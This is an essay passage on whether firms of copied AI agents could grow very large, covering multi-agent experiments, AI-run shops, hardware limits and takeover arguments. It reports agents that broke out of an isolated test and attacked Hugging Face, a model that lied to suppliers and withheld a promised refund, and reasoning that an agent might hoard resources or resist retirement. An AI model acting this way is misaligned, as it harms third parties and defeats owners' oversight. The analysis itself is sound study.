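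Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that AI copies might pass this threshold when people can't, because the copies have the same trained weights, can hand over their complete working notes and can pursue a common objective. But they stress that their results aren't forecasts. They expect regulation, competition among AI providers, shortages of capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent a single giant firm from forming in practice.

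The model also uses the same c for ten agents as for ten million. If coordination gets harder as a firm grows, a c above one in a small team wouldn't prove that a giant firm would work. Today's AI agents appear to be well below that threshold, according to the experiments that Imas and colleagues cite.

A firm made up of copies of one model may also lack some skills. In one example, six coders who write badly and six writers who code badly each have a competence of 1.8 alone. In mixed teams their competence is 5, so they can outperform an AI that is better than any one of them. Wei Dai mentioned a related problem from a paper by Carl Shulman on computer emulations of human brains. A firm that copied one person would get workers with the same values, but that person wouldn't be the best at every job, while copying the best person for each job would produce workers with different values. Wei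 Dai thought an AGI could avoid this choice, because each copy could learn a speciality and probably keep the shared aim.

### Copies that want different things

Most of the case for giant firms depends on copies keeping a shared aim, and it is uncertain whether they would. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that developers can't be sure what an AI agent is trying to achieve, even when they trained it for a particular goal. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code. When a user then complained about a spouse, the model suggested hiring an assassin. Training for one narrow task had changed seemingly unrelated behaviour. A firm that trained thousands of copies for different jobs could have the same problem.

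Copies with identical weights can also come into conflict if their instructions differ. If the owner tells one copy to cut the cost of heating elements and another to improve the kettles, they may well argue about which element to buy, as a human purchasing manager and designer do. Headquarters could instead tell both copies to maximise the whole firm's profit, but each would then need to know much more about the rest of the firm, which brings back Shah's communication costs.

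Agents may also agree with one another but not with their owner. Imas and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in July 2026 with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. The agents found a way to communicate, exchanged some 70,000 messages and developed false beliefs about how the test would score them. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without authorisation. A firm with such agents could easily get them to cooperate but would struggle to control what they cooperated on. The agents also shared a mistake that someone who thought differently might have caught.

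Patel sees this as a serious problem for shareholders. An AI that runs a whole company would know nearly everything about it, while its shareholders would still know little. Copying could increase agency costs between the owners and the firm, even if it removed all of those between managers and workers. Owners who can't check what their firm is doing have a good reason to keep it small, or to divide their money among several firms.

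### Planning without prices from outside

A firm with perfectly loyal agents could still make a bad plan and carry it out well. Patel reports an argument by the essayist Gwern Branwen that a firm's internal planning needs an outside measure of success to correct it, which profit and loss provide in a market economy. Planning inside a firm may work better than a market for a while, but a firm that grows too large risks losing track of what its customers want and what things cost.

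Shah had a similar worry about Wei Dai's separately run divisions. When independent companies compete, the worse ones fail and everyone can see which methods worked, whereas the divisions of one firm succeed or fail together. Wei Dai replied that headquarters could keep separate accounts and close any division that lost money. Shah agreed that this would help, but he had assumed that each division would be the only one of its kind, so the firm would have nothing to replace it with. He guessed that the whole effect was small.

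It might be larger in a firm that owned most of its suppliers. Suppose the merged kettle company makes 300,000 elements a year for $8 each. The element division shows a $600,000 profit if the firm values each element at $10 in its accounts, and a $600,000 loss if it values them at $6. An outside supplier who offered elements for $7 would reveal that the division was inefficient, but a firm that had bought all such suppliers would get no offer. The division's managers could honestly report everything they knew and still not know that a cheaper method existed.

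This limits a firm's market share more than its number of agents. A company with a million AI agents and plenty of rivals would still see outside prices every day. A giant company could also set up competing teams, and Patel suggests giving more money and computing power to the departments that do best. But copies of one model might all try the same methods, so the company would have to make its teams different on purpose. It would also have to pay for several teams when one might be enough, which would use up part of the saving from the merger.

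### When markets get cheaper too

All the arguments for giant firms concern the cost of organising work inside a firm. But as in Coase's example of the telephone, AI may also make it cheaper to deal with other firms. The bicycle maker described earlier made its own frames, forks and wheels and bought its saddles and tyres. If AI cut the costs of both organising and buying by nine tenths, the company would still make the same three parts. But the penalty for wrongly making all five would fall from $35,000 a year to $3,500, so it would matter much less where one firm ended and the next began.

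Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to make markets much easier to use by researching products and comparing prices. They also discuss a way for separate firms to trust each other, using programs that can read each other's code. Each program cooperates only if the other's code shows that it will too. In theory, the agents of a carmaker and a supplier could rule out hold-up this way, which would give the two firms one less reason to merge. But this works only if reading the code shows what a program will do, and it mostly doesn't with today's AI models, whose behaviour even their developers can't fully predict. Hadfield and Koh also warn of two problems that would make markets work worse. An AI buyer may misjudge what its owner wants, and pricing programs have learned to keep prices high without anyone telling them to.

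Klein and Wieczorek (2026) predict in *The Headless Firm* that many firms will break up as markets become cheaper to use. They start from the cost of connecting suppliers' systems. If every pair of suppliers needs its own connection, 20 suppliers need 190 connections and 200 need 19,900. With a common standard, 200 suppliers need only 200 connections. A small company could then combine the services of many specialised AI agents that it doesn't own.

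Somebody still has to check the result. In their model, the cost of checking a task that involves k suppliers is:

b·k^γ + d·r·k²

The first part covers each supplier's own work. It grows slowly if γ is below one, because the same tests can serve many tasks. The second part covers whether the suppliers' contributions agree, and r is the share of suppliers whose work has to match. Suppose b and d are one hour each, γ is 0.5 and r is 0.5. Going from 4 suppliers to 16 raises the first part from 2 hours to 4, but the second from 8 hours to 128. They therefore don't expect the arrangement to work for bank ledgers or safety-critical control systems, where everything has to match.

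Klein and Wieczorek accept that AI could also reduce control loss and let firms grow, as Williamson's model implies. They think this effect will be stronger in fields where knowledge is stable, such as logistics and manufacturing. In medicine, law and software, knowledge goes out of date quickly, and a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients. They therefore expect smaller firms in those fields, along with a few very large companies that run the common standards.

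One weakness in the argument about specialists is that their advantage is an economy of scale, which the largest firm would have too. If keeping a legal research agent up to date costs $1 million a year, a specialist with 100 clients can cover that by charging each of them $10,000. But a firm that owned all 100 clients could spend the same $1 million and share one agent among them. Klein and Wieczorek reply that large firms have more old systems to rewrite and must plan their updates centrally. They assume that these costs rise faster than firm size, and they leave the full test of their model to later work. They disclose that they are both founders of a company that sells technology for such arrangements.

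In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI can make firms smaller or larger depending on the AI's knowledge. The model assumes that every firm can rent the same AI, so no firm can use a better copied manager to take over its rivals. All the AI agents also have the same knowledge, so a copy that can't solve a problem gains nothing by asking another copy. Garicano's reason for large teams would therefore not apply to a firm made up only of identical copies. Such a firm would need another reason to be large, such as a fixed cost that it could spread over more output.

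## What experiments with groups of AI agents and AI-run businesses show

The case for a giant firm of AI copies assumes that the copies can work together with little overhead. Researchers have begun to measure this overhead by giving the same task to one agent and to multi-agent systems of different sizes, in which several AI instances exchange messages as they work on the task. So far, these systems have done much better than one agent on some tasks and much worse on others, and adding members beyond a handful has seldom helped.

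### Tasks that can be split and tasks that cannot

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six kinds of task. They gave single agents and groups the same tools, instructions and computing budget. In some groups, the agents worked separately and their answers were combined without checking. In others, a coordinating agent divided the work and checked the results. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over the models.

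| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Finding information on websites | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide. One agent can read the news about a merger while another goes through the companies' filings and a third works out what the merger means for their operations. A single agent has to do these tasks one after another and tends to run out of budget before it has looked at everything.

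Crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and makes the object. A group with a coordinator assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory. Only the third agent did any necessary work, and the group spent much of its budget on messages.

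Groups that debated as equals did best on office work, at 66 per cent, and on finding information, at 35 per cent. Across all tasks and group types, the average effect of using a group was almost exactly zero.

Kim and colleagues found that groups tend to stop helping once a single agent completes more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. The debating groups were an exception, since they improved on a single agent that already completed 63 per cent of the office work. If the tendency holds for newer models, better agents will need less help from one another on any given task.

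### Messages and mistakes

Groups also needed many more steps. A single agent took about 7 turns of reasoning per task, a group with a coordinator took 28, and a group that combined a coordinator with direct exchanges between members took 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of turns T in a group of n agents:

T = 2.72·(n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. The budget averaged 4,800 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per task. That allows 200 tokens per turn with three agents, but only 31, or about a sentence, with ten. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each agent has too little of a fixed budget left for its own reasoning. However, the figures for six and ten agents are extrapolations, and a company could give a larger group more tokens.

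Separate agents also let mistakes spread. By one measure, they amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times in groups with a coordinator. The measure estimates, from records of the agents' work, how much extra work their failures to coordinate caused, not how many more wrong answers they gave. Separate agents failed at 63 per cent of tasks and single agents at 53 per cent, so the failure rate was only about 1.2 times as high.

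A coordinator catches some mistakes but can't prevent all misunderstandings. The rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and disputes over who does what, was 1.8 per cent with a coordinator alone and 12.4 per cent when members could also contact one another directly.

### Adding more agents to the same task

Most of these groups had only three or four members. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five.

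Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, looked more closely at the effect of the number of agents. They tested groups of one to eight copies of a single model from the Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5 family. The copies took turns discussing a question for three rounds, each reading everything the others had written, and the first copy then gave the answer. As copies were added, the accuracy of large models typically rose to a peak and then fell, while the accuracy of small models fell as soon as there was more than one copy.

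The number of tokens agents read in such a discussion grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Suppose each message is 200 tokens long. In three rounds, four agents write 12 messages and read a total of 13,200 tokens of earlier messages. Eight agents write 24 messages and read 55,200 tokens, about four times as many.

Models can also perform worse on very long texts, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with filler that made every discussion equally long. On abstract algebra, two copies of the large Qwen model answered 61 per cent of questions correctly, four answered 73 per cent and eight answered 65 per cent. They conclude that the effort of coordination, rather than the length of the text, causes the decline.

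The evidence for this is thin, because each subject had only 17 questions, which the groups answered three times. The peak was 37 correct answers out of 51, and eight agents got 33. A difference of four answers could easily be luck. It is harder to dismiss the result for the large Llama model, whose accuracy on logical reasoning dropped by 27 percentage points between one agent and eight.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) takes its name from a book by the software engineer Frederick Brooks, who argued that adding people to a software project can slow it down. Wu and colleagues had groups of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, using the Chinese model Kimi K2. Tokens per agent fell as groups grew to about eight agents, then rose. Wu and colleagues call eight the empirical optimum.

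But tokens per agent are a poor measure of efficiency when the task stays the same. Suppose one agent builds a shop with 10,000 tokens, while a group of eight uses 5,000 each. The group uses half as many tokens per agent but four times as many in total. In the experiment, total tokens kept rising with the number of agents, so a single agent used the fewest. A larger group might still have been worth the extra tokens if it built better applications or finished sooner, but this part of the study did not measure either.

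Wu and colleagues also tested a team with specialised roles and a coordinator on five applications. The team completed 84 per cent of the required functions, compared with 51 per cent for MetaGPT, an earlier system that also gives agents different roles, but used four times as many tokens. In a separate comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the team completed 86 per cent and Claude Code 82 per cent. The two used about the same number of tokens, but the team took a third longer.

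All these studies measure the best size of a team, which is different from the best size of a firm. A firm with 100,000 agents could divide them into 25,000 teams of four, each with its own task. The limit on the firm's size would then depend on how well the teams combined their results, and an experiment with eight agents and one exam question provides little evidence about that.

### When a group beats one agent on the same budget

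Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, developed a theory that can be applied to groups of any size. They start from three constraints: an agent can read only a limited amount of text at once, messages lose information, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

If one agent could read every report, it would never do worse than a hierarchy, because passing reports through more levels can only lose information. But an agent can read only a limited amount, so a large group still needs levels, like the firm of copied managers described earlier.

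Suppose the agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 55 per cent of the time. Each agent's edge over guessing is 10 points, its 55 per cent chance of being right minus its 45 per cent chance of being wrong. If three such agents vote independently, the majority is right 57.5 per cent of the time, an edge of 15 points. A level of three-agent voting therefore multiplies a small edge by about 1.5.

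Messages and shared mistakes reduce this gain. Let e be the chance that a message reverses a vote, and let r be the chance that all three agents vote alike because they think alike. For a small edge:

gain per level = (1 − 2e)·(r + 1.5·(1 − r))

Each added level makes the group more accurate, up to a ceiling, if the gain is above one, and brings it closer to guessing if the gain is below one. The table shows what happens when groups of three report to groups of three, and so on.

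| Votes reversed by messages | Chance that all three think alike | Gain per level | Accuracy with 243 agents (5 levels) | Accuracy with 59,049 agents (10 levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 1.26 | 65% | 87% |
| 5% | 80% | 0.99 | 54.7% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.84 | 52% | 51% |

In the first row, adding agents always helps a little, and accuracy approaches 97 per cent. Messages lose information at every level, as in Williamson's account of control loss. Here the loss doesn't limit the size of the group, because each vote combines evidence from several agents. Orders passed down from one agent at the top aren't combined in this way, and Liu and colleagues show that a message merely passed along a chain gets less reliable with every step.

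The group also has to beat a single agent that gets the whole computing budget. In the first row, each added level triples the number of agents and multiplies a small edge by 1.26, so the group wins only if tripling one agent's budget would increase its edge by less than 26 per cent. The group also needs a budget large enough to cover its messages, and it loses its advantage as it nears its ceiling.

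Shared mistakes are a particular problem for a firm made up of copies. In the second row, 59,049 agents are no better than one, because most of their votes repeat the same opinion. Kim and colleagues tried combining different models in 13 mixed groups, with little success. Those with a coordinator did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than groups made up only of the stronger model, and those that debated did 2 points better.

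Liu and colleagues tested their theory only in simulations that followed its assumptions. Nobody yet knows which row of the table describes a particular AI model. Most work in a firm also doesn't involve voting on yes-or-no questions, and agents with different tasks may have fewer chances to repeat one another's mistakes.

### Experiments with hundreds of agents

In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) studied groups closer to the size of a real organisation, with 8 to 512 agents, and recorded more than 1.5 million interactions. They gave larger groups more work, as a growing firm would have, by breaking tasks into more connected parts.

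Venkatesh and Cui tracked each claim an agent made to see whether other agents split off a new task from it, revised it, contradicted it or merged it with other claims. As groups grew, the agents produced new tasks and contradictions faster than they merged results. At the rates Venkatesh and Cui estimated, 64 times as many agents would make the largest chain of activity about 34 times as large, but the largest merger of claims only about 6 times as large. The group would produce much more material without agreeing enough on what to do with it.

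The agents also did unequal amounts of work, even though they were copies of one model. In the largest groups, the most active tenth of the agents did about a third of the work. Agents tended to respond to claims that others had already responded to, so agents that made popular claims early stayed at the centre of the discussion.

Groups did best with a moderate amount of coordination, and 68 per cent of the runs with the most coordination failed. Difficult tasks could explain part of this, since they may cause both more discussion and more failures. But Venkatesh and Cui also made agents merge their results whenever merging fell too far behind. This consistently raised the success rate, most of all where merging had been furthest behind, so unmerged work was probably one cause of the failures. It also suggests that better organisation can move the limit.

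The models in this study included GPT-4o mini and a small version of Qwen2.5, both from 2024. The models in the other experiments were also well behind the best ones by late 2026. Newer models may write clearer messages and catch more of each other's mistakes, but a single agent can also do more alone, so the advantage of using a group could grow or shrink.

Every group in these experiments communicated in text. Kim and colleagues point out that models might one day exchange their internal states directly, as Patel expects, and that this could change how costs grow. The experiments also kept some resources fixed that a company could change. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, distinguish adding agents from giving them more memory, better tools or more rounds of discussion. A company could do all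 of these at once.

Newer models have run in much larger numbers. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once in September 2026. A company can therefore operate about as many agents as a large firm has employees. But these figures don't show whether 30,000 agents get more done per agent than 300 would, or even whether the 30,000 worked together on anything.

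### Businesses run by AI

An agent that works well on short tasks may still run a business badly. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

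In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to keep the shopkeeper in check. The chief executive reduced the discounts but approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused. Both agents were versions of Claude, so the chief executive probably shared some of the weaknesses it was supposed to correct.

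In the second version of Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. Andon Labs reported that the model also lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it never paid. An owner who looked only at the bank balance would have missed this behavior, which is the kind of agency cost that copying an agent would multiply.

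These trials show that AI agents have become better at running a very small business. Running a vending machine takes hardly any coordination, so the trials can't show whether an agent could manage a large business.

### Firms that adopt AI

Most evidence from ordinary firms is still about whom they hire. In a 2025 study, the economists Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger counted American firms as adopters of generative AI if they had advertised jobs for people to introduce it, and compared them with firms that had not. Junior employment at the adopters fell relative to senior employment, mainly because they hired fewer juniors.

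This doesn't show whether adopting AI makes firms larger or smaller. A firm that replaces ten junior employees with software has fewer people, but it may take customers from its rivals and sell more than before, so whether it has grown depends on the measure. Large American firms have similarly gained a greater share of assets than of employees. Firms also choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already have been growing faster or planning to hire fewer juniors.

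## Whether growth rate, failure and outside limits would hold for AI agents

A firm whose AI agents worked together perfectly could still grow slowly, collapse or run out of customers. Of these limits, Penrose's limit on the rate of growth seems the most likely to loosen, because it comes from the time people need to learn how a firm works.

### Growth without years of training

*What fully automated firms will look like* describes hiring and training as a severe bottleneck for today's firms, and one that copying agents would remove. A copy of an experienced agent starts with everything the original learned about the firm. The owner could also copy a whole team, so its members would already know what to expect of one another, which is much of what Penrose thought newcomers lacked.

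Somebody still has to teach the first agent. If that takes two years of an experienced manager's time and the firm then makes 1,000 copies, the teaching comes to less than a day per copy. The firm would have to teach again when it entered a new business, but each time it could teach one agent and copy it.

The pace of growth then depends on what the firm needs but can't copy, such as people who check the agents' work. Suppose a firm has 20 reviewers who know it well, and each can check the work of 50 agents. If Penrose's limit lets the firm add 10 per cent more reviewers a year, it can go from 1,000 agents to only 1,100, however cheap another copy is. If better tools also let each reviewer check 100 agents, it could have 2,200. The firm could let agents check one another instead, but the AI chief executive in Anthropic's shop was far too lenient with the AI shopkeeper. As long as owners insist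 on human checks, some of Penrose's limit remains.

### Chips, power and money

Computers are also in short supply. Liu (2026), in *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*, reports that research firms at an industry forum in October 2026 expected power and the grid, the speed of construction, immature technology and funding, as well as chips, to hold up the expansion of American data centres.

AI data centres will use roughly 70 per cent of the world's supply of DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. Even if makers of phones and laptops got none, the data centres could have only 43 per cent more until somebody built new factories. Three companies make about 90 per cent of DRAM. The head of Micron, one of the three, expects supply to be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028, but this forecast deserves some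 caution because Micron benefits when worried customers order early. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* is more hopeful and forecasts that new factories and suppliers will ease the shortage of components by late 2027 or early 2028.

Power may be a longer-lasting problem. TechRadar cites a report by the insurance broker Howden, which found that American data centres' demand for power has grown by 19 per cent a year since 2000, while the grid has grown by 2 per cent a year. Data centres took up 5 per cent of the grid's capacity in 2025. If both rates continued, they would need about 11 per cent in 2030 and all of it by 2045. AI companies can build their own power stations, and Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on gas turbines, but the turbines need fuel that other industries also want.

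Lenders also affect the pace. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, planned to invest $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026 and paid $846 million in interest in a single quarter, according to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. In the same article, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warns that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders from the same few customers. Forss (2026) similarly argues in *The AI infrastructure paradox* that announced demand is a poor guide to lasting investment. Chips could therefore be scarce now and plentiful in a few years, if the factories get built and some of the orders never arrive.

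These shortages limit the whole industry more than any one firm, since a firm can outbid others. If the total number of chips stayed the same, a firm with 1 per cent of them could double its share every year for more than six years, while a firm with 25 per cent could double only twice. Faster growth would also cost more, because the firm would have to pay higher prices to win chips from others. Uzawa's model would then still apply, but the rising cost of growth would come from hardware instead of overworked managers.

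A small AI firm could grow much faster than Penrose's limit would allow if its owners could do without human checks. A very large one could grow only about as fast as people and machines could build chip factories and power stations.

### Whether a firm can copy itself

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen argues that good firms don't take over because evolution needs variation, selection and replication, and firms have only the first two. Firms differ greatly in efficiency and the worse ones often fail, but the best firm doesn't produce copies of itself that spread from one industry to the next. A division that becomes a separate company may have none of its parent's strengths, and a company that a good firm buys tends to keep its old character. Firms struggle even to preserve their own culture as they grow and replace their founders.

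Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had made a similar argument in 2007 in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, using an equation from evolutionary biology named after George Price:

change in the average of a trait = covariance of relative success and the trait

Suppose half of all firms make 10 units an hour and half make 12, so the average is 11. The efficient firms leave 11 successors for every 9 that the others leave, so the two groups' relative success is 1.1 and 0.9. The covariance between relative success and output is the average of 0.1 × 1 and −0.1 × −1, or 0.1. If each successor is exactly like its parent, the next generation will average 11.1 units. If successors keep only half of their parent's difference from the average, it will average 11.05, and after four generations only a sixteenth of the original difference will remain. Yudkowsky thought corporate inheritance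 was poor because so much of a company's character comes from a few senior people, who can't work at two companies at once.

Branwen's claim seems a little too strong, since franchise chains reproduce their methods in thousands of places, at least where the work is simple enough to describe in a manual. But the Indian textile mills support the claim, because their owners hadn't adopted many management practices long used elsewhere until consultants helped them.

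An exact copy of software can perform as well as the original, so a firm made of software could replicate itself in a way that ordinary firms cannot. Its owner could copy the best sales department to fifty countries, and the firm would not lose knowledge of how it used to work. But the firm would also be easier to steal. A carmaker can hire a rival's engineers today without getting the rival's whole way of working, while anyone who stole an AI firm's files might get nearly all of that firm's way of working. For this reason, *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that intellectual property will become the essence of a firm.

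Exact copying also removes the variation that selection needs. If every firm in the example made exactly 11 units, the average would stay at 11 whichever firms survived. Yudkowsky described imaginary self-copying machines with encrypted instructions, which would hardly evolve because any error would ruin the whole copy. The owner of an AI firm would have to introduce differences on purpose, or let people or agents improve the design directly. Yudkowsky thought the complex features of ordinary companies come mainly from deliberate design.

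### Flaws that all copies share

A firm made up of copies of one AI agent might survive many accidents that would destroy an ordinary firm. If a fire or a lost contract closed one branch, the owner could start the same branch elsewhere. But copies share their flaws, so a trick that makes one agent transfer money to a criminal may well work on all of them.

The table shows how much this matters for a firm with 100 branches, each with a 7 per cent risk of failing in any year. Surviving branches replace any that fail, so the firm ends only if all 100 fail in the same year.

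| Part of the 7 per cent risk that all branches share | Time until the firm has a 50 per cent chance of having failed |
|---|---|
| None | Practically unlimited |
| 1 percentage point | 69 years |
| All 7 points | 10 years |

A branch is equally risky in every row, but the firm's expected lifespan depends almost entirely on how much of that risk is shared. If all of it is shared, 100 branches give no more protection than one.

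The same risk could affect separate firms that rent the same model. If their risks were independent, an economy of 100 firms would lose about seven a year, and the others could take over their customers. If the risk were fully shared, the economy would lose none in most years and all 100 in about one year out of fourteen. The formula that produced a Pareto distribution from steady growth and random death assumes that firms die independently, so it would not describe an economy with shared risk.

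Real AI agents probably fall between these extremes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a false belief, but it may have spread through their messages rather than arisen because the agents were alike. Copies are also easier to repair, because engineers who find a flaw in one agent can correct it in all of them, whereas a company has to retrain each employee who has a bad habit. A shared flaw is most dangerous when it causes damage before anyone notices it.

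### Replacement by a newer model

Companies also replace AI models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, and set its retirement from ChatGPT for October. If retirement after about six months counted as death, AI models would look much shorter-lived than listed companies, half of which last about ten years.

When a firm goes bankrupt, its staff leave, its creditors sell the machines and its customers go elsewhere. By contrast, when OpenAI retires a model, it keeps the computers, the money and most of the users, and shifts them to a newer model. Retiring a model resembles a factory replacing its machines, or a company appointing a new chief executive. A company can also keep the old model's files and run it again later, whereas nobody can reassemble a firm whose employees left years ago.

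Replacing AI models quickly doesn't limit the company's size, because a new AI model can start with hundreds of millions of users on its first day. In the model of growth and death, a small new firm replaces each one that dies.

Retirement after six months would limit an AI agent that gathered resources for a goal of its own. The agent would have little time to accumulate resources, and it would lose everything it controlled through its owner. This limit would fail if the agent had moved resources out of its owner's reach, if its successor had the same goal and carried on, or if the owner could not carry out the replacement. An agent that understood this would also have a reason to prevent its retirement, since survival is among the means that Bostrom expects most agents to seek.

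### Rivals, customers and the law

The kettle company described earlier stopped growing at 300,000 kettles because of demand rather than management, so a company run by AI would stop there too. Even if AI reduced the cost of a kettle from $20 to zero, the most profitable output would rise only to 400,000. The company could enter other markets, but so could every other company with good AI.

Demand would limit even an agent that wants resources for its own use, as long as other people owned the factories. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, could use any number of computers, but it would have to pay for them, and to get the money it would have to sell something people wanted. Demand would not limit an agent that could make everything it needed or take it without paying.

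AI rivals have so far been close in capability. Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into an index of how capable AI models are, and counts 17 changes of the leading model from February 2024 through June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. Before this period, GPT-4 had led for 352 days, but no later model has led for 100 days.

This overstates how often the leading company changed. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and lost it after 96 days to o1, another OpenAI model, which led for 98 days. GPT-5 lost its lead to GPT-5 Pro, also from OpenAI, by less than half a point on the index, which is well within the margin of error. Still, no company has got far ahead and stayed there. The gap between countries is longer. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from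 four to fourteen months.

A court can order a company to sell a division whether people or machines run it. But such remedies could be weaker when an AI model does the division's work, because the company could sell a copy and keep the model, whereas it would lose engineers who left with the division. Authorities would have to make the company give up computers, customers or the right to use the model. They could also struggle to enforce any ruling against a company the government had come to depend on.

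### Hanson's doubt about a single project

Robin Hanson doubts that one AI project could get far ahead of its rivals. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought it likely that a project could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or months, and then perhaps take control of the world. If such a project started with a thousandth of the world's resources, it would have to double them about once a week to match the rest of the world in ten weeks. The world economy at the time took about fifteen years to double.

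Hanson objects that the rest of the world is also trying to innovate. In his view, intelligence means being good at many different mental tasks, each of which needs its own well-made parts. A small project would have to improve thousands of these parts faster than everyone else combined. Better software helps people write still better software, but it helps the project's rivals too. Keeping discoveries secret would mean giving up income that would help the project grow, while selling them would let others build on them. Hanson compares the idea of a single superintelligent machine to someone in the year 1000 imagining that one blacksmith could invent industry and rule a city with it.

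Since then, companies have improved many skills at once by training one general model on more data with more computing power, which fits poorly with Hanson's picture of thousands of separate parts. But several companies did this at about the same time, as he would have expected.

A small lead matters more when everyone grows faster. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, seven months behind. If the leader doubles in size every fifteen years, it is 3 per cent larger than its rival. If it doubles every year, it is 50 per cent larger, and if it doubles every month, it is 128 times as large. Rivals that have kept up so far could fall far behind if growth became fast enough and they couldn't shorten the delay.

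### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility for countries, and calls its conclusions tentative. The argument is that once machines can do all work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Growth might then speed up as an economy gets larger. In Forethought's example, an economy that starts at size Y₀ has this size after t years:

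Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − k·Y₀·t)

An economy's percentage growth rate at any moment is k times its current size, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. The table starts with one country at 60 and the rest of the world at 40. With k set to 0.001, they initially grow by 6 and 4 per cent a year.

| Years | Leading country | Rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
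| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives the leader an infinite economy after 16.7 years, so it must stop holding before then. The leader would have to pull ahead before land, energy or the limits of technology slowed its growth. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

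The argument is harder to make if the other countries trade freely with one another, because they then act as a single economy, and the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks it could pass half, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A share of a quarter can't rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, from a third to eight thirds, the American share would be 73 per cent. A leader would also have to cope without foreign suppliers. No country can make advanced chips entirely on its own, for example, so a sudden end to trade could cut the leader's output badly for a time.

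Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. The leader has to discover new technology, while other countries can take apart machines they buy, train their models on the answers of the leader's models, or steal the technology. AI companies in the leading country would also compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, so many of the new robots would probably be built there. Stopping this would take a large government effort and make the leading country poorer for a while. Forethought therefore thinks a country could outgrow the rest only if it tried hard to prevent copying. A group of allies that restricted exports might manage this more easily than one country.

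Secrets might be easier to keep if AI agents did the research, because few or no people would know enough to pass them on. But this assumes that the agents are loyal and their computers are secure, and a foreign buyer could still take a robot apart to learn how it works.

A country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would control far more energy than everyone else, even after others had caught up in technology. But a country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of the resources in space, and Forethought does not settle whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything.

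A single company would have a harder time. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and would have to build more machines and factories than the rest of the world before losing it. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that acquired $1 trillion of it could reach $512 trillion in nine months if its capital doubled every month. But Forethought estimated that capital would at first double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, passing $400 trillion would take almost nine years, during which the company would have to hold off both its rivals and its government. According to a later note to the article, faster doubling is more plausible, assuming AI has first greatly improved itself. One advantage the company would have over a country is that it could more easily refuse sales that helped its rivals.

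### Grace's comparison with corporations

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks corporations reveal a gap in the usual argument for AI risk. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out that argument in three steps:

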